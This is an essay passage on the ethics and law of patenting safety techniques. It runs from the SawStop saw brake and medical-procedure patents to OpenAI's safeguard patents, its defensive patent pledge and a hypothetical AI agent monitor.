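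In 2015 SawStop filed a complaint against Bosch with the US International Trade Commission, which can block imports that infringe patents. In January 2017 the commission found that Bosch had infringed two of the four patents still in dispute, and it barred Bosch from importing the saw or selling imported units.

The law required the commission to consider public health before imposing a ban. In *Certain Table Saws Incorporating Active Injury Mitigation Technology and Components Thereof* (2019), the U.S. International Trade Commission accepted that the public had an interest in saws of this kind. But it held that SawStop's portable saw was a reasonable substitute and that SawStop could make enough of them. Bosch objected that more types of shop sold the REAXX, so a ban would mean fewer people buying a saw with this protection. The commission answered that the test was whether the public could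 buy one at all. That test does not account for customers who would have bought a REAXX at a local shop but bought an ordinary saw instead.

The two companies settled in August 2018 on secret terms. Bosch could presumably have returned to the American market under a licence, but it later told the CPSC that it had no plans to sell such a saw there again.

### What a compulsory brake would have cost

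CPSC proposed a rule in 2017 and revised it in 2023. Under the revised rule, a saw could cut no deeper than 3.5 millimetres into a test probe that moved towards the blade at one metre per second. Manufacturers could meet that limit by any method.

On the day of the 2023 vote, Commissioner Feldman wrote to SawStop that, according to CPSC staff, the rule could raise the cost of a saw by more than $1,000 (Feldman, 2023), though the staff's figures are more complicated.

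| Per saw, in 2021 dollars | Bench saw | Contractor saw | Cabinet saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra manufacturing cost | $193–651 | $321–1,002 | $321–1,002 |
| Total cost, with spare parts and the loss to people priced out | $338–1,210 | $531–1,376 | $576–1,276 |
| Expected benefit if the brake is 90% effective | $3,153 | $5,175 | $11,579 |

The totals above $1,000 include more than the price. Staff expected shop prices to rise by up to $700 for bench saws, the small portable type that makes up most of the market, and by up to $1,000 for larger types. The cheapest bench saws, which cost less than $140, would have risen to at least $400. Total sales might have fallen by 17% to 50%, and some people would have kept an old saw or used a different tool. CPSC still estimated a net benefit of $1.28 billion to $2.32 billion a year. That estimate appears to leave out CPSC's own 10% allowance for injuries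 the brake would not prevent, which would lower the net benefit to roughly $1.1 billion to $2.1 billion.

None of these price estimates includes royalties. The parts for the brake cost $58 to $74, and much of the rest was for redesigning saws and refitting factories. Manufacturers would have had to pay for that work even if the patent had been free. At SawStop's old rate, the royalty would have been one of the smaller costs.

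SawStop's power to refuse a licence was a bigger problem. CPSC admitted that small manufacturers might fail to get acceptable terms and would then probably have to leave the market. The SBA Office of Advocacy, the government's own small-business office, predicted in its *Comment Letter CPSC Table Saws* (2024) that most or all of them would leave. Stanley Black & Decker wanted CPSC to make SawStop promise fair and reasonable terms before passing the rule, but CPSC had already said it had no legal authority to license patents or control prices.

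### One patent of more than a hundred

In February 2024 SawStop offered to give up one patent, No. 9,724,840, on the day CPSC's proposed safety rule took effect. "We will not allow this patent to be an obstacle to a safer future," said its chief executive, Matt Howard (Yaniz, *SawStop to Dedicate Patent to Public Amid Proposed Safety Rule*). Howard said opponents of the rule had named this patent as their main obstacle. If they were right, it was worth far more than a hundredth of SawStop's patent collection. But CPSC planned to bring the rule into force three years after finalising it, so SawStop could have enforced the patent until then.

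Howard told a CPSC hearing that his company, SawStop, was "not a gatekeeper". In May 2024 SawStop sued Felder, an Austrian manufacturer whose saw senses a hand before it touches the blade. CPSC had cited that saw, which costs over $25,000, as evidence that other companies could find their own solutions. The suit relied on three of SawStop's other patents. Feldman and Dziak (2024), in *Statement of Commissioners Peter A. Feldman and Douglas Dziak*, argued that the suit proved Howard wrong and that the rule would cost consumers substantially more than CPSC had been led to believe. The companies settled within three months, according to Patsnap's *SawStop vs. Felder KG*.

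CPSC announced in August 2025 that it was dropping the rule. President Trump had removed the agency's three Democratic commissioners in May, according to Morrison Foerster's *CPSC Declares a Regulatory "Turning Point"*. Feldman, now acting chairman, said that CPSC would not "hand unfair market advantages to foreign competitors"; a German company has owned SawStop since 2017. Consumer advocates called the decision "politics and cruelty" in ConsumerAffairs' *CPSC drops key safety rules on table saws*. CPSC formally withdrew the rule on 29 September, according to the Federal Register (2025).

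The CPSC dropped its table-saw rule at the same time as rules on off-road vehicles and aerosol dusters, so SawStop's patents were probably not the main reason. But the company's refusal to commit to licence terms gave the rule's opponents one of their best arguments. SawStop never had to give up the patent because the rule never took effect. Some of its older patents have expired, and Felder and Altendorf now sell expensive saws with other safety systems. In 2023 the cheapest saw with SawStop's brake cost $900.

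The manufacturers deserve much of the blame for the first few years, when they could have licensed the brake for a royalty that now looks modest. SawStop's conduct from about 2009 is harder to defend. It refused licences to companies that asked for them, then had a competitor's saw removed from the market while most buyers could not afford a SawStop.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

SawStop needed patents to keep control of its saw brake because competitors could take it apart and copy it. An AI company can hide a training method or an internal filter about as well as the Chamberlens hid their forceps. It may then have no patent to waive, so Volvo's decision to let other carmakers use its seat belt patent is a poor guide to what the company should do.

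Insulin is a closer match for techniques that depend on data and know-how. The University of Toronto had to share its methods, work with a manufacturer and test the insulin produced before the licences were of much use. An AI company that shared a filter might likewise have to help its rivals check that their versions worked.

The two kinds of invention also differ in whom they protect. A woodworker who pays extra for a brake is mostly protecting their own fingers, so SawStop could build a business without any law requiring its product. The customer gets little from a filter against weapons instructions, so there is less reason to expect the market to spread it. (Some AI safeguards, such as those against dangerous medical advice, do protect the user, and customers may well pay for them.)

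A saw brake also protects its user whether or not other saws have one. Someone looking for help with a weapon can try several chatbots and use whichever has no filter, so a filter on half of them may prevent much less than half of the harm. Withholding such a filter from rivals is therefore worse than withholding a saw brake, but sharing it may achieve little if even one capable rival declines to install it. Swedish belt makers, for example, chose a cheaper design even though Volvo's was apparently free, and saw manufacturers turned down the brake when they could have licensed it.

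SawStop's history suggests that governments should settle licence terms before requiring a technique. CPSC spent years on a rule without knowing whether the patent owner would license the technology or what it would charge, and it had no power to order a licence. AI regulators could face the same problem with a secret method, and they would have no published patent to read.

The Davy lamp shows why the number of companies that adopt a safety technique can be a poor measure of its success. Mine owners responded to the safer lamp by sending men into more dangerous seams. An AI company with a good filter might similarly release a model it would otherwise have held back, and the public could be no safer than before.

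## Whether patenting a safety technique is defensible

A patent on a safety technique lets its owner stop others from using it, which can leave their products more dangerous than they need to be. Defenders argue that inventors need a reward, that patents require them to publish their methods, and that an inventor who holds the patent can prevent someone else from patenting the method and restricting its use. Critics answer that blocking others from using a technique exposes people to harm that someone already knows how to prevent, that royalties slow adoption, and that many techniques would have been invented without patents.

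Doctors have argued about a similar question since at least 1847, when the first ethics code of the American Medical Association (AMA) called it "derogatory to professional character" for a physician to patent a surgical instrument or a medicine. The AMA had accepted patents on devices by the mid-1950s, but in 1995 its ethics council opposed patents on medical procedures, meaning ways of operating, treating or diagnosing. The council's report, one of the background papers to the AMA's *7.2.3 Patents & Dissemination of Research Products* (2022), covers most of the arguments on both sides. Procedures are a useful comparison for AI because many alignment methods and safeguards are also sequences of steps, which a rival can carry out without buying anything from the inventor.

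### Whether inventors need the reward

If rivals can copy a technique cheaply, investors may refuse to fund the next one. On this argument, a patent owner does no wrong by excluding people from a technique that would not exist without patent protection.

The weak point in the case for patenting a safety technique is the claim that the technique would not otherwise exist. The AMA council admitted that surrogate embryo transfer, a fertility procedure that cost between $500,000 and $1.25 million to develop, was an "obvious counterexample" to its view that new procedures mostly need curiosity and creativity. But Americans could patent procedures from the early 1950s and rarely did, and medicine still advanced rapidly until the late 1970s. That is good evidence that medicine as a whole did not depend on procedure patents, though it cannot show how many expensive procedures nobody developed.

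The World Medical Association's *Statement on Patenting Medical Procedures* (1999) points out that doctors have reasons besides patents to improve their methods, including salaries, reputations and legal duties. AI labs have other reasons too, since they have to keep their models under control before they can sell them, and a new technique gives them a head start while rivals catch up. The argument that patents are needed to reward invention is stronger for an expensive safeguard that mainly protects third parties. But a patent is a poor reward for that kind of invention, because it is worth only what others will pay for a licence. A rival whose customers do not care about the safeguard will go without it unless a regulator requires it.

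The public's gain also depends on how soon someone else would have invented the same technique. Suppose the prospect of a patent leads a company to invent a technique today, but only half the industry can use it for the next 20 years. Without patents, someone would have invented it *d* years from now, and everyone could have used it from then on. If harm falls in proportion to use, the patent provides the equivalent of 10 years of full protection, compared with 20 − *d* years without patents. The patent is therefore better for the public only if the technique would otherwise have taken more than 10 years to invent.

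More generally, if a share *s* of the industry can use the technique during a patent of *T* years, the lead *d* must exceed (1 − *s*)*T*. If a 20-year patent is licensed to 95% of the industry, *d* must exceed one year. The model is crude, but it suggests that an owner's licensing policy matters more than whether the owner has a patent.

### Whether a patent gets the method published

A patent looks good if the alternative is secrecy. In 2007 the AMA council, citing the Chamberlen family's secret obstetric forceps, judged secrecy at least as harmful as a procedure patent, because outsiders can't test a secret procedure for safety. But it rejected disclosure as a reason to allow patents, because doctors already have a duty to share what they know and a patent would reward them for something they should do anyway.

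That reply works only for people who have the duty. The World Medical Association distinguishes doctors from companies on this point, so anyone applying the argument to an AI company must first show that the company has a similar obligation.

The council also replied that a doctor who may read about a technique but may not perform it has not really received it, and this argument does carry over to AI safety. It is slightly overstated, since a rival can still learn from a patent, look for a way around it and use the method after it expires, but none of that protects current patients. Patents can also delay publication, because lawyers tell inventors to say nothing before they file, and some inventors wait until the patent office has made its decision.

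Another weakness of the disclosure argument in AI is that patents will tend to reveal methods that were likely to come out anyway. A company gains most from a patent when rivals could work out the method themselves, as they could with a seat belt. If the company can hide the method on its own servers, it has less reason to publish it in exchange for a right it could hardly enforce.

### Patenting to keep a method open

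The University of Toronto patented insulin so that nobody else could monopolise it. The history of sewage treatment shows what can happen when public researchers don't patent their work.

In 1913 chemists working for the city of Manchester were developing the activated sludge process, which cleans sewage by mixing it with sludge full of bacteria and blowing air through the mixture. Walter Jones, a businessman, applied for a British patent that October. Within two weeks he had also hired Fowler, the scientist directing the city's experiments, without the city's knowledge. Two of Fowler's colleagues described their results to a scientific society in April 1914. When the city found out about Fowler's second job that autumn, it feared it would have to pay royalties on work it had largely funded. Jones let the city use the process for free and buy equipment at cost plus 10%.

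Other cities did not get these terms. An American appeals court later held that Jones was the rightful inventor because he had turned a laboratory discovery into a working process, which the chemists' paper did not explain how to do. If Manchester had patented the process first, or published a fuller description before October 1913, it might have kept the process free for everyone.

The defensive argument is therefore sound, but it justifies only obtaining a patent and perhaps using it against someone who sues, not charging rivals for a license or refusing them one. Publishing the technique early and in detail often serves the same purpose for less money. A company that patents for this reason should promise to use the patent only defensively, in terms that also bind the patent's next owner.

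### What exclusion costs

The AMA council thought the most compelling objection was that a patient might need a patented procedure, have no alternative and be unable to get it. An owner can cause this by refusing licences or charging too much for them. The WMA describes a commercial version, in which a hospital buys an exclusive licence and advertises itself as the only one in the region offering the procedure. That hospital gains patients because neighbouring hospitals cannot give theirs equally good treatment.

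A patent can also do harm even if its owner never sues. The price of a patented device includes the licence fee, but nothing marks a procedure as patented, so a doctor who tries a new technique or works out a variation alone may infringe without knowing it. The council feared that doctors would therefore stick to older methods. AI engineers are in much the same position, and a small company without patent lawyers may drop a safeguard because it cannot tell whether somebody owns it. This risk is the best argument against obtaining a patent at all, though a clear public promise not to enforce the patent removes most of the problem.

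The objection to royalties is weaker. The council argued that small fees add up over many operations, but admitted there was little evidence on whether procedure patents raise or lower the cost of care. The royalty on SawStop's brake would have cost little compared with redesigning the saws. A refusal to license stops every company that obeys it from using the technique, while a moderate fee will probably delay some companies and stop a few.

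Collecting the fee can also intrude on privacy. A patent owner might have to search medical records to find out which doctors were using a procedure. The owner of an AI monitoring patent would similarly need to look inside a rival's systems, which may hold customers' private conversations.

The council also noticed doctors advertising techniques as "patented" when there was little or no proof that they worked. A patent does not show that a technique works, so these advertisements mislead customers.

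### Pallin's incision

In April 1990 Samuel Pallin, an eye surgeon in Arizona, removed a cataract through a V-shaped cut that sealed without stitches. He patented the method after a journal declined to publish it. In 1993 he sued Jack Singer, a Vermont surgeon who used a similar curved cut. BioWorld reported that Pallin wanted between $2,500 and $10,000 a year. The AMA council reported that about 40% of American eye surgeons used a stitch-free cut by 1995, and that as many as 2,000 could have faced similar claims.

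Pallin later offered Singer a licence for a dollar, and then a free one for life, if he would drop his challenge to the patent. Singer refused. The licence would have covered only him, and *In the Eye of the Patentholder* (Rengarajan, 1999) reports that he feared any deal leaving the patent intact would encourage Pallin to pursue other doctors.

The case ended on 28 March 1996 with a consent order, which the judge issued after urging the two sides to settle. It declared the disputed claims of the patent invalid, found that Singer had not infringed, and barred Pallin from enforcing any part of the patent against anyone. Pallin still announced a victory because 25 of his 29 claims had survived. Singer said his legal fees exceeded $500,000, and medical societies paid part of them.

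The evidence against Pallin's patent was that several surgeons had reached much the same solution at about the same time, and at least one, James Gills, had apparently done so before him. This supports the view that many techniques would appear even without patents. But the case can show little about the ethics of valid patents, because this one should never have existed. Rengarajan concluded that better examination at the patent office could have met the doctors' concerns. Even so, defeating this weak patent took nearly three years and half a million dollars, which few small AI developers could afford.

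Other doctors besides Pallin were also asking for money. The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that one had demanded royalties from hundreds of obstetricians for determining the sex of a fetus from an ultrasound image, and that about 500 urologists had received bills for a treatment that critics called decades old.

### How Congress protected doctors

In July 1996 the House of Representatives voted 295 to 128 to stop the patent office from spending money on issuing patents for medical procedures. Drug and biotechnology companies, worried about their own patents, negotiated a narrower rule with the doctors' groups. Mossinghoff (1996), in *Remedies Under Patents on Medical and Surgical Procedures*, explains that the negotiators kept the existing rules on what people could patent and what counted as infringement, and changed only what a patent owner could win in court.

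Their rule became 35 U.S.C. § 287(c). A doctor who performs a patented procedure still infringes, but the patent owner cannot get damages, legal fees or a court order against the doctor or the hospital. The protection does not cover patented devices, drugs or biotechnology. It also excludes patents with an effective filing date before 30 September 1996, so it would not have helped Singer.

Mondaq's *Enforceability of Medical Procedure Patents Under 35 USC 287(c)* reports that several district courts have since decided how far the rule goes. In the 2020 Myco case, a federal appeals court confirmed that doctors are still infringers under the rule. Klarquist's *Patent Defenses* notes that a patent owner may therefore still have a claim against someone who induces or helps doctors to infringe, such as a company that sells them equipment for the procedure.

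The rule protects the person who has to act for a patient from patent suits, but manufacturers can still sue each other. An AI version might protect a hospital that runs a patented safety check on a chatbot it has bought, but probably not a rival AI company, which is in the position of the manufacturer.

### From owning a patent to using it

Under the AMA's 1995 opinion, it was unethical to "seek, secure, or enforce" a patent on a medical procedure. In June 2007 its ethics council proposed allowing such patents as long as nobody used them to limit access, but the delegates rejected the change, according to Patient Care's *AMA*. Later that year the council proposed a new text that condemned using patents, trade secrets or confidentiality agreements to limit the availability of procedures.

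The current opinion follows that approach. It says physicians "may ethically patent their discoveries or products", but should not use patents or secrecy to limit availability or let a patent "languish". They should license it in ways that encourage better technology. The World Medical Association still holds that patenting a medical procedure is itself unethical, and says more than 80 countries prohibit it.

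The AMA's present rule is the better model for companies. The stricter rule rests largely on what doctors owe to patients and to one another, while the present one is based on how the owner's conduct affects the supply of a treatment, a test that can also be applied to companies. It also covers owners who neither use the invention nor license it. Its weakness is that nearly any fee limits availability a little, and the opinion does not specify how much limitation is unacceptable.

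Priceonomics similarly observed of Volvo that enforcing a patent, "even if justifiable, is still a choice". A company can obtain a patent for defensive reasons and decide years later whether to charge for it. It must justify each decision separately, and its original reason for filing may no longer apply.

### When the law can force a licence

A compulsory licence is permission that the state grants to use a patent without its owner's consent, usually in return for payment. Section 308 of the Clean Air Act, which Congress added in December 1970, provides one for pollution control. Under U.S. Code's *Mandatory licensing* (2018), all of these conditions must hold:

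- Somebody needs the patented invention to meet the Act's standards for new industrial plants, hazardous air pollutants or new vehicles.
- The invention is in public or commercial use, or meant for it, and is not otherwise reasonably available.
- There is no reasonable alternative.
- Its unavailability may substantially reduce competition or tend to create a monopoly.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) applies to the Attorney General, who may take the matter to a federal court. After a hearing, the court may order a licence on terms it considers reasonable. Under the rules in EPA (2022), the company that wants the licence must first have made reasonable efforts to get one from the patent's owner, and each application can cover only one patent. The process could therefore be very slow if the owner has a hundred patents, as SawStop does.

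The power has hardly mattered in practice. The Congressional Research Service (CRS) says in *Compulsory Licensing of Patented Inventions* that agencies have used this provision and similar ones for nuclear energy and plant varieties "infrequently at best". There is no well-known case of a court ordering a licence under section 308. The government also has "march-in rights" over inventions made with federal money, but it had not invoked them in three decades, according to CRS. *Public Patent Powers*, an article in the *Michigan Law Review*, reports that agencies refused several requests to license federally funded drugs in this way. The threat of a compulsory licence may have led some patent owners to settle privately, but this is hard to know.

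Section 308 would still have helped with table saws, where regulators wanted to require a brake but had no power over the patents on it. For AI, it would not help with voluntary safeguards, because it applies only when the law already requires a result that nobody can achieve without the patent. It also covers only the patent, not the data and know-how.

### A sewage plant and the butter of the poor

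Courts can reach a similar result by refusing to order an infringer to stop. Milwaukee opened a large activated sludge plant in 1925, and the company that held Jones's American patents sued. In *City of Milwaukee v. Activated Sludge* (1934), the appeals court agreed that the patents were valid and that the city had infringed them, but it lifted a lower court's order to stop using the process. The order would have left the city pouring raw sewage into Lake Michigan, next to more than half a million people.

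The patent owner suggested treating the sewage with chemicals instead. The judges replied that "no risk should be taken" with so many lives and lifted the order. Milwaukee still owed damages, so in effect it got a licence without negotiating one. This protection may not have covered Milorganite, the fertiliser the city made from the sludge. According to Evans, one of the appeal judges, the district court later barred the city from selling it, and the city appealed.

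In the other case, the Wisconsin Alumni Research Foundation held the patents of Harry Steenbock, a University of Wisconsin scientist. He had found that exposing food to ultraviolet light gives it vitamin D, which helps prevent and cure rickets. Denman (1944), in *Vitamin Technologists v. Wisconsin Alumni Research Foundation*, put the foundation's licence income at about $7.5 million by the end of 1939. The foundation licensed the process for flour, oats and yeast but not for margarine, although rickets mostly affected the poor, who spread margarine on their bread. Wisconsin was a dairy state, and its legislature had asked Congress to ban margarine.

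The foundation said it had worried that margarine makers would falsely claim to match butter. The judges saw no reason to expect more fraud from them than from its existing licensees, whose advertising the foundation already supervised. When the foundation asked for a rehearing, the court held that refusing to license margarine makers was against the public interest, which alone was enough to deny the foundation both a court order against the infringer and a share of the infringer's profits.

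The ruling carries less weight than it seems to, because the court had already declared the patents invalid and preferred to rest its decision on that. But there was a good reason to treat the two owners differently. Milwaukee's opponent would have closed a working plant, and it kept its right to be paid. The foundation had withheld a remedy from the people who needed it most for some twenty years, and it would have lost its right to be paid as well.

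The Milwaukee judges drew on five earlier cases in which courts had refused injunctions, though none had as much at stake. Nobody seems to have counted how often courts have since refused one to protect health or safety. In 2006 the Supreme Court confirmed in *eBay v. MercExchange* that a winning patent owner has no automatic right to an injunction and that judges must consider the public interest. Import bans follow separate rules, which let SawStop remove Bosch's saw from the market. A rival also has to infringe before it can find out whether a court will let it continue, so a cautious company may leave the safeguard out.

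### Three compromises for one monitoring method

Suppose Alder, the invented company with the filter, develops a monitor for AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. The monitor is a small model that reads each action before the agent takes it, compares it with what the user asked for, and pauses the agent if it tries something like deleting its own logs. Alder spent $15 million developing the monitor and has patented it. Its rival Birch sells $400 million worth of agents a year. Cedar, a company of ten people, offers a model that anyone can download for free.

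| Terms | Birch pays | Cedar pays | How Alder recovers its $15 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence at 0.5% of sales | $2 million a year | Nothing, unless there is a minimum fee | In seven and a half years from Birch alone |
| Public purchase for $25 million | Nothing | Nothing | At once, from taxpayers |
| Free licence for safety uses | Nothing, if its use qualifies | Nothing, if its use qualifies | From its own agents and any paid licences |

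Companies that contribute patents to technical standards often promise licences on "fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory" terms. Under that promise, Alder could not refuse Birch a licence or charge it more than a similar company. Agreeing on what is reasonable is difficult, and it gets harder if a regulator starts requiring monitors, because Birch then has to pay whatever Alder asks. Alder should therefore publish its rate before any such rule exists. A percentage of sales would suit Birch well enough, but even a modest minimum fee could be too much for Cedar, and a fee for each download would be nearly impossible to collect.

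A government could buy the patent and let everybody use it. In 1839 France gave Louis Daguerre a pension in return for publishing his photographic process, although he had arranged for an English patent days earlier. In 1998 the economist Michael Kremer proposed a way to set the price. The government would invite sealed bids for a patent and offer the owner more than its value as estimated from the bids. It would let everybody use most of the patents it bought, but sell a few, chosen at random, each to its highest bidder, so that bidders had a reason to bid honestly.

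The extra payment matters for Alder's monitor because rivals will base their bids on their own profits and ignore most of the benefit to other people. The government should also buy the code, the test cases, any foreign patents and some of the engineers' time.

Alder could license the monitor free for safety uses and charge for other uses, but the boundary is hard to draw. Birch might use the monitor to stop harmful actions and then train its agent on the ones the monitor caught. The agent would make fewer mistakes, making it both safer and easier to sell. If the licence depends on Birch's purpose, its lawyers may advise against using the monitor at all, the same chilling effect that worried the AMA. A clearer licence would let anyone run, study and improve the monitor on their own models for free, whatever they gained from it, and charge only those who sold the monitor as a separate product.

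That last version seems best for Alder. Alder needs the monitor for its own agents whether or not anyone pays for a licence, and $15 million is a small part of a frontier lab's spending. Public purchase makes more sense when the inventor is a small research company with no agents to sell, since a free licence might leave it with nothing. Any owner should at least offer a licence at a reasonable royalty. If Alder refused to license the monitor to Birch at any price, it could no longer appeal to its need for a reward, because it would be turning down payment.

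## AI companies' patents and their promises not to enforce them

OpenAI has patents or pending applications on at least four safeguards, while Anthropic has applied for almost no patents. OpenAI has promised to use its patents only in defence. Anthropic has joined a group of companies that license AI patents to one another. Neither arrangement clearly lets every rival use a patented safety technique, because OpenAI's promise has broad exceptions and the group's licence covers only its members.

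### What the two companies own

The fullest public count is in *What Is OpenAI Actually Patenting?* (2026), by the patent-analysis firm PatentVest. In July 2026 it counted 69 OpenAI patent families, which are sets of related filings, often in different countries. OpenAI filed 49 of them itself, all since mid-2022, and got the other 20 with two start-ups it bought in 2024, the chip designer Rain Neuromorphics and the database company Rockset. OpenAI often files the same invention in several ways, so PatentVest thinks the 69 families describe only about 35 inventions. These numbers are approximate. *OpenAI Patents*, by the patent-research firm GreyB, gives 75 families in one place and 58 in another.

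Anthropic owned about 17 patent families, of which it had originally filed one and acquired the rest. IBM appears in the patent records for the oldest. The patent Anthropic filed itself, granted in August 2025, covers an AI agent that operates a software interface.

PatentVest concludes that OpenAI patents its products and not its science, and that it has patented no alignment methods and left "no real fence around safety". The conclusion about safety doesn't fit the firm's own summaries, which include these four filings:

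| Filing | Purpose | Method | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US2024362421A1 | Flag sexual, hateful, violent and self-harm content | A classifier, trained in a loop that repeatedly cleans its data and retrains it until the results settle | Published application |
| US12387007B2 | Remove personal information from text | A large model learns which details are private in context, then a small model learns from it and does the work | Granted |
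| US2025348183A1 | Stop an agent taking dangerous actions on a computer | A safety layer reads the agent's description of its next action and can block it | Published application |
| US12406207B2 | Keep rule-breaking custom chatbots out of OpenAI's store | Another model checks each chatbot before release | Granted |

All four are safeguards, and the third closely resembles the monitor that Alder patented in the earlier example. The first two inventions are entirely about safety, while the last two include safety checks as parts of a larger product.

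Hughes (2024), in *OpenAI's large language model (LLM) patents*, quotes a claim from a granted OpenAI patent on text editing that includes the step "aligning the language model based on the output text using machine learning". A rival infringes the claim only by carrying out every step, so it doesn't give OpenAI control over alignment in general. Another OpenAI filing, which PatentVest groups with the chat interface, describes using reactions such as a thumbs-up as training feedback.

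PatentVest worked mostly from the descriptions in the patents and did not analyse their claims, which define what a patent legally protects and are usually much narrower. The table therefore shows what OpenAI has described, and the patents may protect only part of that.

PatentVest also suggests that OpenAI patents what competitors can observe and keeps the rest secret. This fits features such as a document editor well, but it fits the first two safeguards in the table less well, because outsiders cannot observe OpenAI training a classifier.

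Some AI companies do patent their science, although PatentVest suggests otherwise after comparing OpenAI with Anthropic. Google holds American patents on the Transformer, the design behind most current language models, and on dropout, a common training technique. Its rivals have used both for years, and there is no well-known case of Google suing any of them over either. Evidently, a company can patent a technique without stopping the rest of the industry from using it, but its rivals then depend on its choosing not to sue.

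### What the patent office has not yet published

If OpenAI filed a patent application for a new monitor in December 2025, it would normally be published 18 months later, in June 2027. A rival could search the records throughout 2026, find nothing and build the same monitor.

US patent applications normally become public 18 months after filing, or on the day of grant if that comes sooner. Hughes found that OpenAI had obtained some patents within nine or ten months of filing, so PatentVest's warning that everything OpenAI has filed since roughly early 2025 was still invisible in July 2026 is slightly too strong. But some applications stay hidden for longer than 18 months, because applicants can ask the US patent office not to publish them before grant.

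The absence of alignment patents is therefore good evidence of what OpenAI chose to do until about the end of 2024, but weak evidence of what it has done since. According to GreyB, OpenAI's filings rose from single digits in 2022 to more than 40 in 2024, so a large share could still be unpublished.

### Why publishing a method does not keep its improvements free

OpenAI published its research on training from human feedback without patenting it. The basic method is now prior art, so nobody can patent it. But someone who adds a non-obvious step to it can patent the version with that step.

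Suppose Alder publishes its output filter, and Birch then finds a way to get the same protection at a tenth of the cost by reading signals inside the model. Birch could patent the cheaper version. Everyone could still use Alder's original, but most companies would soon want Birch's, and all of them, including Alder, would need Birch's permission to use it. The University of Toronto worried about the same problem when Eli Lilly applied for a patent on a better way to purify insulin.

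Alder can lower this risk by also publishing the variations it has thought of, even those it has no plans to build. Publishing a variation makes it harder for anyone to patent the same idea later. Some risk remains because Alder cannot publish improvements that nobody has thought of yet.

Some of OpenAI's patents build on published work. According to PatentVest, OpenAI's own publications are sometimes the closest prior art to its patent filings, including its filings on text editing and image generation.

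The moderation classifier is probably another case. In August 2022 OpenAI released a paper, *A holistic approach to undesired content detection in the real world*, on how it built such a classifier. The paper covers content categories, labelling instructions, data quality checks, and a way of finding rare training examples. OpenAI's *New and improved content moderation tooling* announced that the company had also released its evaluation dataset and would give developers building on its models free access to the classifier. OpenAI then appears to have applied for a patent on much the same method.

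OpenAI could apply for a patent after publishing its 2022 paper because American law gives inventors a one-year grace period. The application has a 2024 publication number, so OpenAI probably first filed it between mid-2022 and mid-2023, within the grace period. Europe has no general grace period, so a European application filed after the paper would probably fail. A British company could then use the published method at home but might need OpenAI's permission to use it in the United States. Readers of the 2022 paper might reasonably have thought that OpenAI had given the method away.

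### OpenAI's pledge, clause by clause

OpenAI's promise about its patents was public by October 2024, although the current page is dated February 2025. In August 2024, Hughes noted that OpenAI was accepting a shorter patent term to get its patents faster, and took this as a sign that it wanted at least to be able to enforce them. This is consistent with the promise, since a company also needs granted patents to countersue.

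OpenAI pledges "to only use our patents defensively" but doesn't define "defensively". The natural reading is that OpenAI will sue for infringement only after someone has attacked it. Birch could then screen its agents' actions using OpenAI's method without asking or paying. On a looser reading, defensive use could include protecting OpenAI's market position, and the pledge would give Birch little protection.

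The pledge excludes any party that threatens or asserts a claim against OpenAI, starts a proceeding against it, or helps someone else do so. These exclusions are not limited to patent claims. A newspaper that sued OpenAI over copyright would lose the pledge's protection, and OpenAI could then sue it for patent infringement over the tool it used to remove personal details from readers' comments. Asking the patent office to cancel a doubtful OpenAI patent might count as a proceeding, and testifying as an expert against OpenAI might count as help.

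These terms are much broader than a defensive pledge needs, since a company can deter patent suits by excluding only those who bring them. OpenAI excludes every kind of claimant, which lets it use its safeguards as leverage in disputes that have nothing to do with patents.

The last exception is for anyone who engages "in activities that harm us or our users". The American intellectual-property law firm MBHB argues in *OpenAI’s patent licensing “promise” is not what it seems* (2024) that this could cover competing with OpenAI or even criticising it, and wonders in a footnote whether its own article would count. A company might also be harming OpenAI's users if its chatbot gave bad answers to customers it shared with OpenAI.

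A court would probably not count ordinary competition as harm. If it did, the pledge would not protect the companies most likely to need it, and judges tend to avoid readings that make a promise meaningless. The clause may be aimed at fraudsters and hackers, but a cautious rival has to plan for the broader reading. So does a security researcher who publishes a way around OpenAI's safeguards, because the company could easily describe that as harm to its users.

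MBHB adds that OpenAI gave up very little, because software patents are difficult to enforce and the company relies mainly on trade secrets. OpenAI also had only 11 granted American patents in October 2024, while Microsoft had received over 1,800 in 2023 alone. GreyB now counts 46 granted OpenAI patents, so the pledge covers more than it did then and its wording matters more.

### Whether OpenAI could go back on it

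MBHB calls OpenAI's pledge "an aspiration, not an obligation". The firm says that a statement on a website is not a contract, that OpenAI can change or withdraw the pledge at any time, and that the pledge would give an accused infringer no defence. It also doubts that the pledge would bind anyone who bought the patents.

That probably understates the legal position of a company that relied on the pledge. American courts can stop a patent owner from enforcing a patent against someone it misled into thinking it would not sue, if that person relied on this belief and enforcement would now harm them. A rival that built OpenAI's action screen into its agents because of the pledge could make that argument. It would have to show that it knew about the pledge and acted on it, so its engineers should record that they are relying on the pledge when they decide to use the screen.

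The English ruling that let Moderna withdraw its vaccine pledge is only a partial guide to how a court would treat OpenAI's promise. OpenAI's page lacks the kind of boilerplate warning the judge relied on, and an AI company might be able to show it had acted on the promise. Most of OpenAI's patents are American, so an American court would probably decide any dispute.

In other ways OpenAI's pledge is weaker than Moderna's. Moderna's pledge ran for the length of the pandemic, which gave the court a period to interpret. OpenAI's specifies no period, and its exceptions depend on how the other party behaves. If OpenAI enforced a patent against a rival, it could therefore argue that it had never withdrawn the pledge and that the rival had stopped qualifying for it.

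Commercial pressure on OpenAI could also change. PatentVest found that OpenAI had started no patent lawsuits and had no licensing programme, and it thinks the portfolio looks defensive. But OpenAI confidentially filed in June 2026 to go public, and PatentVest points out that shareholders may expect the company to make money from its patents. Once listed, OpenAI would also have a reason to attach the usual boilerplate if it restated the pledge in a press release.

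OpenAI has used firmer terms elsewhere. On 22 April 2026 it released Privacy Filter, a model that removes personal information from text, which it presents as infrastructure for building with AI safely. According to *Privacy filter* (2026), a blog post about the release, the model masks eight kinds of detail, including names, addresses and account numbers, and anyone can download it under the Apache 2.0 licence.

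The Apache licence gives users permission under any OpenAI patents that the released software would otherwise infringe. They lose that permission if they file a patent suit claiming that the software infringes, but not if they compete with OpenAI or sue it over copyright. OpenAI has a patent on removing personal information, which is also what Privacy Filter does, though it's unclear whether Privacy Filter uses the patented method. The licence protects a company that installs Privacy Filter in either case, but a company that builds its own tool using the patented method can rely only on OpenAI's pledge. OpenAI could give such companies most of the same protection by offering the Apache terms for its safeguard patents in general, not just for the software it releases.

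### The Shared AI License Foundation

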